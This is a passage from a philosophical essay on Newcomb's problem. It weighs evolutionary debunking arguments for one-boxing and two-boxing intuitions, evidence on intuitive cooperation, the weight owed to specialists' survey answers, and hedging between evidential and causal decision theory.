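Deliberation saves c in the one-shot games, so it is worthwhile if the effort reduces the payoff by at most c(1 − p). With b = 4, c = 1 and this reduction uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, natural selection favours dual-process cooperators once p reaches about 0.3. At that point they deliberate in 70% of meetings and cooperate in 30% of one-shot games. If p is 0.8, they deliberate in 20% of meetings and cooperate in 80% of one-shot games.

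If one-boxing comes from a habit like this, people should move towards two-boxing as they think longer. That would fit decision theorists' preference for two-boxing, but it would not show that they are right, because Bear and Rand defined deliberation as finding the act with the better causal payoff. The prediction also depends on how deliberation costs are distributed. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) notes that under a different distribution, agents who defect by intuition and cooperate after thinking can succeed instead.

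### Whether people cooperate before they think

Bear and Rand's model was meant to explain experiments in which people gave more to a common project when they had to decide quickly. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, summarised in APS's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, found that relying on intuition increased cooperation where selfishness always earned the most.

Later results were mixed. The *Registered replication report* (2017) combined repeats of the original experiment at many laboratories. Among participants who kept to the time limits, those who decided quickly gave 10 percentage points more than those who waited, compared with 15 points in the original study. But the difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone. According to Mosleh and Rand, 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. Those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the time pressure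 may have had no effect.

Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed tests to deal with this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, analysed 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. They found a small positive effect, but detected no effect when they excluded six experiments in which participants read instructions to rely on emotion. *Altruism, fast and slow?*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies of giving with more than 12,000 participants, found an overall effect very close to zero.

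So it is doubtful that people cooperate more when they think less. This weakens the evidence for Bear and Rand's model but matters less to the debunking argument, because a slow, considered reaction can also come from habit. Delton and colleagues' model makes no prediction about how quickly people decide.

The larger gap in this explanation is between cooperating and one-boxing. Leaving the $1,000 helps nobody, so a habit of generosity would have to carry over to a case where no one benefits from it. Shafir and Tversky found a little evidence of a connection, since people's answers about prisoner's dilemmas partly predicted whether they one-boxed. The social habit is a plausible cause of the one-boxing intuition, but this has not yet been established.

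### The same test applied to two-boxing

Two-boxers' intuitions may also reflect habit. People constantly meet correlations between their acts and things they cannot influence, and they usually do well to ignore them. Suppose that out of 1,000 such correlations, only one would remain once the agent took into account everything she knows about herself. Acting on any of them loses her 1 unit of value, and acting on the one that remains also gains her an average of 100. If she can't tell which one that is, acting on all of them loses her 1,000 units and gains her 100. She does better to ignore them all, even when success is measured by average results, as it is in EDT.

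A person who grew up in such a world would find it natural to reason that the contents of the box are already settled, so she should take the extra $1,000. She would find this natural whether or not CDT is right about the rare case in which the correlation is real, so by the same test her intuition doesn't support CDT.

Each argument involves a habit that followers of the rival theory would also have had reason to pick up. A habit of leaving small gains alone is useful by CDT's standard where people remember how others have behaved, and a habit of ignoring non-causal correlations is useful by EDT's standard where few of those correlations are real.

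The arguments need not conflict, even though one supposes that people were good at judging character and the other that good predictors were rare. Friends and neighbours who could predict someone's behaviour would usually deal with her again, so causal reasoning already gave her a reason to keep their trust. The two-boxing habit would have hurt her only with accurate predictors she would never meet again, or with people whose ability to read her did not depend on anything she did. Frank's argument about blushing suggests that people of the second kind may not have been so rare. No one has tested either explanation by measuring what sort of predictors people grew up with and how they choose between the boxes.

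CDT's agreement with the two-boxing intuition is also weak support for the theory because CDT was designed to agree with it. Stalnaker and those who followed him developed CDT with Newcomb's problem in mind, and they wanted it to recommend two-boxing. Jeffrey, by contrast, published EDT four years before Nozick's article appeared, so he can't have designed it to recommend one-boxing. The two-boxing intuition may still be a good reason to want a causal theory, but CDT's agreement with it should not count as a second reason.

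Later cases are a better test. In one Andy Egan published in 2007, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like them gone but cares much more about staying alive, and he is nearly sure that he isn't a psychopath. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under the simplest form of CDT, he should press it, because pressing wouldn't make him a psychopath and he starts out confident that he isn't one. Most readers think he shouldn't. Some causalists have changed the theory in response, while others reject the intuition.

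### What debunking arguments leave standing

A defender of either intuition can reply that a useful habit may track a good reason. Fear of heights evolved because it kept people alive, yet heights are dangerous, and a person who feels the fear has evidence of the danger. The reply works when the habit would not have been useful without the reason it is supposed to track. But causal and evidential connections occurred together in the situations that formed the habits. Cooperating with a neighbour, for example, both caused her later cooperation and was a sign of it. Both theories recommended the habit in those situations, so we cannot tell from its success which connection mattered.

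Assortment may be an exception. Mosleh and Rand found that intuitive cooperation evolved in sparse networks, where cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours, even when repeated games were less common. Some of the habit's success would then come from correlation alone. An evidentialist could say that the habit tracks this correlation, which evidentialists count as a reason to cooperate, but a causalist would deny that the correlation is a reason, as with the cooperators at the richer nesting site.

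The test may also prove too much. If natural selection would have given people the same intuitions whichever theory of rationality were true, then perhaps no intuition about rationality is evidence for anything, including the intuition that more money is better than less. But EDT and CDT agree in nearly all ordinary choices, and people's success in those choices is some evidence that their habits fit whatever the two theories have in common. That success is uninformative only about choices where the theories disagree.

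Philosophers can also say that they rely on arguments, not gut reactions. The dominance argument and the expected-value argument are both valid, but each depends on a premise about which kind of independence matters, and people accept or reject that premise largely because of how it strikes them. They are still relying on an intuition, though it is now about a principle and not a verdict on one case. That is some improvement, because a principle applies to many cases and can fail in any of them. But the principle is still open to debunking, since someone who has always ignored non-causal correlations will find CDT's premise attractive for the same reason that she finds two-boxing attractive.

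Finally, evolutionary fitness is not the standard of rationality. A habit may have left people with more descendants and still be foolish by their own standards, so its usefulness doesn't show that one-boxing or two-boxing is rational. Nor does the fact that a habit evolved show that the behaviour is irrational.

### Outlandish cases

Lewis reported in 1979 that some people would rather not consult their intuitions about Newcomb's problem, because they considered it one of those "goofball cases" that are too unlike real decisions. He had some sympathy with distrust of far-fetched examples in other areas of philosophy, but he didn't think it was a good reason to dismiss Newcomb's problem, because if the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, decisions with this structure are common in real life.

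Distrust of these intuitions is partly justified, because intuitions are most trustworthy where people have had feedback on similar choices, and nobody has had feedback on an infallible predictor. But the same distrust should then apply wherever feedback is missing. Someone who rejects only the examples that are awkward for her theory is using the theory to select the evidence for it. A causalist who sets aside the one-boxing intuition because predictors are fanciful can't treat the smoking lesion as an ordinary case, since it rests on a false medical hypothesis. If an evidentialist sets aside the lesion for that reason, she should be equally wary of Egan's button and of dilemmas between exact copies.

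A more consistent policy is to give an intuition less weight the further its case is from experience. A predictor who is right 60% of the time after half an hour's conversation is closer to experience than one who has never failed in two million attempts. Unfortunately, most surveys have used the second kind of predictor.

### Whether specialists deserve more weight

If specialists in decision theory lean towards taking both boxes because they understand the arguments better, their leaning is evidence for CDT. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent their opinions are.

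In the survey, 19 specialists favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. If each had a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others, the likelihood ratio in favour of two-boxing would be (0.55/0.45)^11, or about 9. But the same calculation for LessWrong readers, of whom 726 favoured one box and 78 favoured two, gives a 57-digit ratio in favour of one-boxing. That figure is not credible, because most of the readers had seen the same posts, and their answers are closer to a handful of independent opinions than to 804. Specialists also share teachers and textbooks. If their 27 answers counted as only three independent ones in the same proportion, the ratio would be about 1.3.

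*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* adds that two-boxers were more likely to be atheists and physicalists, and that specialists in decision theory held these views more often than other faculty. The correlation between two-boxing and atheism was only 0.125, which would account for less than 2% of the variation in answers. Still, specialists differ from other philosophers in more than their knowledge of decision theory. One guess in the post is that computer science research on programs that can read each other's code would move new graduate students towards one-boxing, but not enough to match LessWrong users.

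Expertise is most reliable where experts find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. Decision theorists never get this feedback on Newcomb's problem. Their opinions probably still deserve some extra weight, because they have noticed mistakes that beginners make, such as supposing that the choice affects what is in the opaque box. A better measure than specialists' opinions would be how students' answers change after a course that gives both sides equal time, compared with the answers of similar students who have not yet taken it.

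### Choosing while unsure between the theories

If intuitions and expert opinion leave an agent unsure which theory is right, she still has to choose. She could follow whichever theory she finds more likely, or she could take account of how much is at stake according to each theory.

Nozick favoured a mixture. In a book of 1993, he proposed that evidential and causal value both give reasons to act, and that an agent should weigh them together. His weights measure how much force each kind of reason has. William MacAskill proposed in 2016 that the weights should instead be the agent's degrees of belief in the two theories. The arithmetic is the same. Let e be the weight on EDT and 1 − e the weight on CDT. According to EDT, one-boxing is better by hL − s, and according to CDT, it is worse by s. One-boxing therefore wins when

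e(hL − s) > (1 − e)s, or e × h > s/L.

If an agent doubts that the predictor's record applies to her, the same condition holds with her confidence that it does in place of e, her confidence in EDT. The thresholds for a 90% accurate predictor are therefore the same as before. An agent who is 99% sure of CDT should still one-box when the small prize is the usual $1,000. If the small prize is $500,000, an agent should one-box only if e is above 62.5%. With that prize, the agent at the start of this section would one-box if she took her intuition at face value, which would make her 70% confident in EDT, but she would two-box once the debunking argument had lowered her confidence to 54%. With the usual prizes, she would one-box either way.

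The formula also fits Nozick's observation that people change their minds as the small prize varies. If the predictor is 99% accurate, leaving a small prize of one cent requires a weight on EDT of about one in 98 million, and leaving one of $979,000 requires about 99.9%. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues mention their own study, in which people were more likely to one-box when EDT had more at stake. They take such results as some support for hedging between theories. But a firm evidentialist who doubted the predictor's record would be just as sensitive to the prizes, so such results don't show whether people are uncertain about the decision theory or about the predictor.

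MacAskill and colleagues' other arguments for hedging between the theories do not depend on surveys. Suppose the transparent box is empty and the predictor is 99% accurate. CDT is indifferent between the two choices, while under EDT one-boxing is worth $980,000 more. Even someone who is 90% sure of CDT seems to have a reason to take one box and none to take both. Now put $980,000 in the transparent box. EDT becomes indifferent, and CDT favours taking both by $980,000, so even someone who is 90% sure of EDT should take both. Neither theory alone recommends taking one box in the first case and both in the second. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a $5 book that proves which theory is correct. With lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it, yet under either theory the person choosing should save the $5 and act on that theory at once.

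Hedging between EDT and CDT requires a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a scale is easier to find for EDT and CDT than for moral theories, because EDT and CDT can value every outcome alike and differ only in the probabilities they use. They admit that a regress is a harder problem. An agent who is unsure between EDT and CDT should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. They assume some solution exists but don't offer one.

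Their main argument concerns an altruist. One box holds one dose of a life-saving drug, and the other holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected one-boxing. One-boxing is better by 8.8 expected lives under EDT and worse by one life under CDT. An altruist with only 1% credence in EDT would take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is far less than 0.99 × 1. But if other people face similar choices and reason as she does, which they may, her one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too. This increases the advantage of one-boxing under EDT and leaves its disadvantage under CDT unchanged. If her choice raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, one-boxing becomes the better choice when there are more than 1,025 such people.

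MacAskill and colleagues think the future could easily contain that many, citing an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 more lives. The size of the correlation is harder to defend because, as in the voting example, an agent who has already seen the choices of many similar people learns little from her own. If her choice raises the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, she needs 10,250 people instead. Correlations can also lower the stakes under EDT, halving them if an evil twin faces the same choice with sums half as large and gives the winnings to a cause that undoes the agent's good work.

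If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people who choose as she does, the argument works on some ways of comparing infinite outcomes for any confidence in EDT above zero. An altruist would then return to CDT only if she were certain that EDT is false. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt this way of hedging rather than as a reason to one-box. An agent who cares only about her own money doesn't face this problem, because other people's boxes are worth nothing to her. She can go on comparing e × h with s/L.
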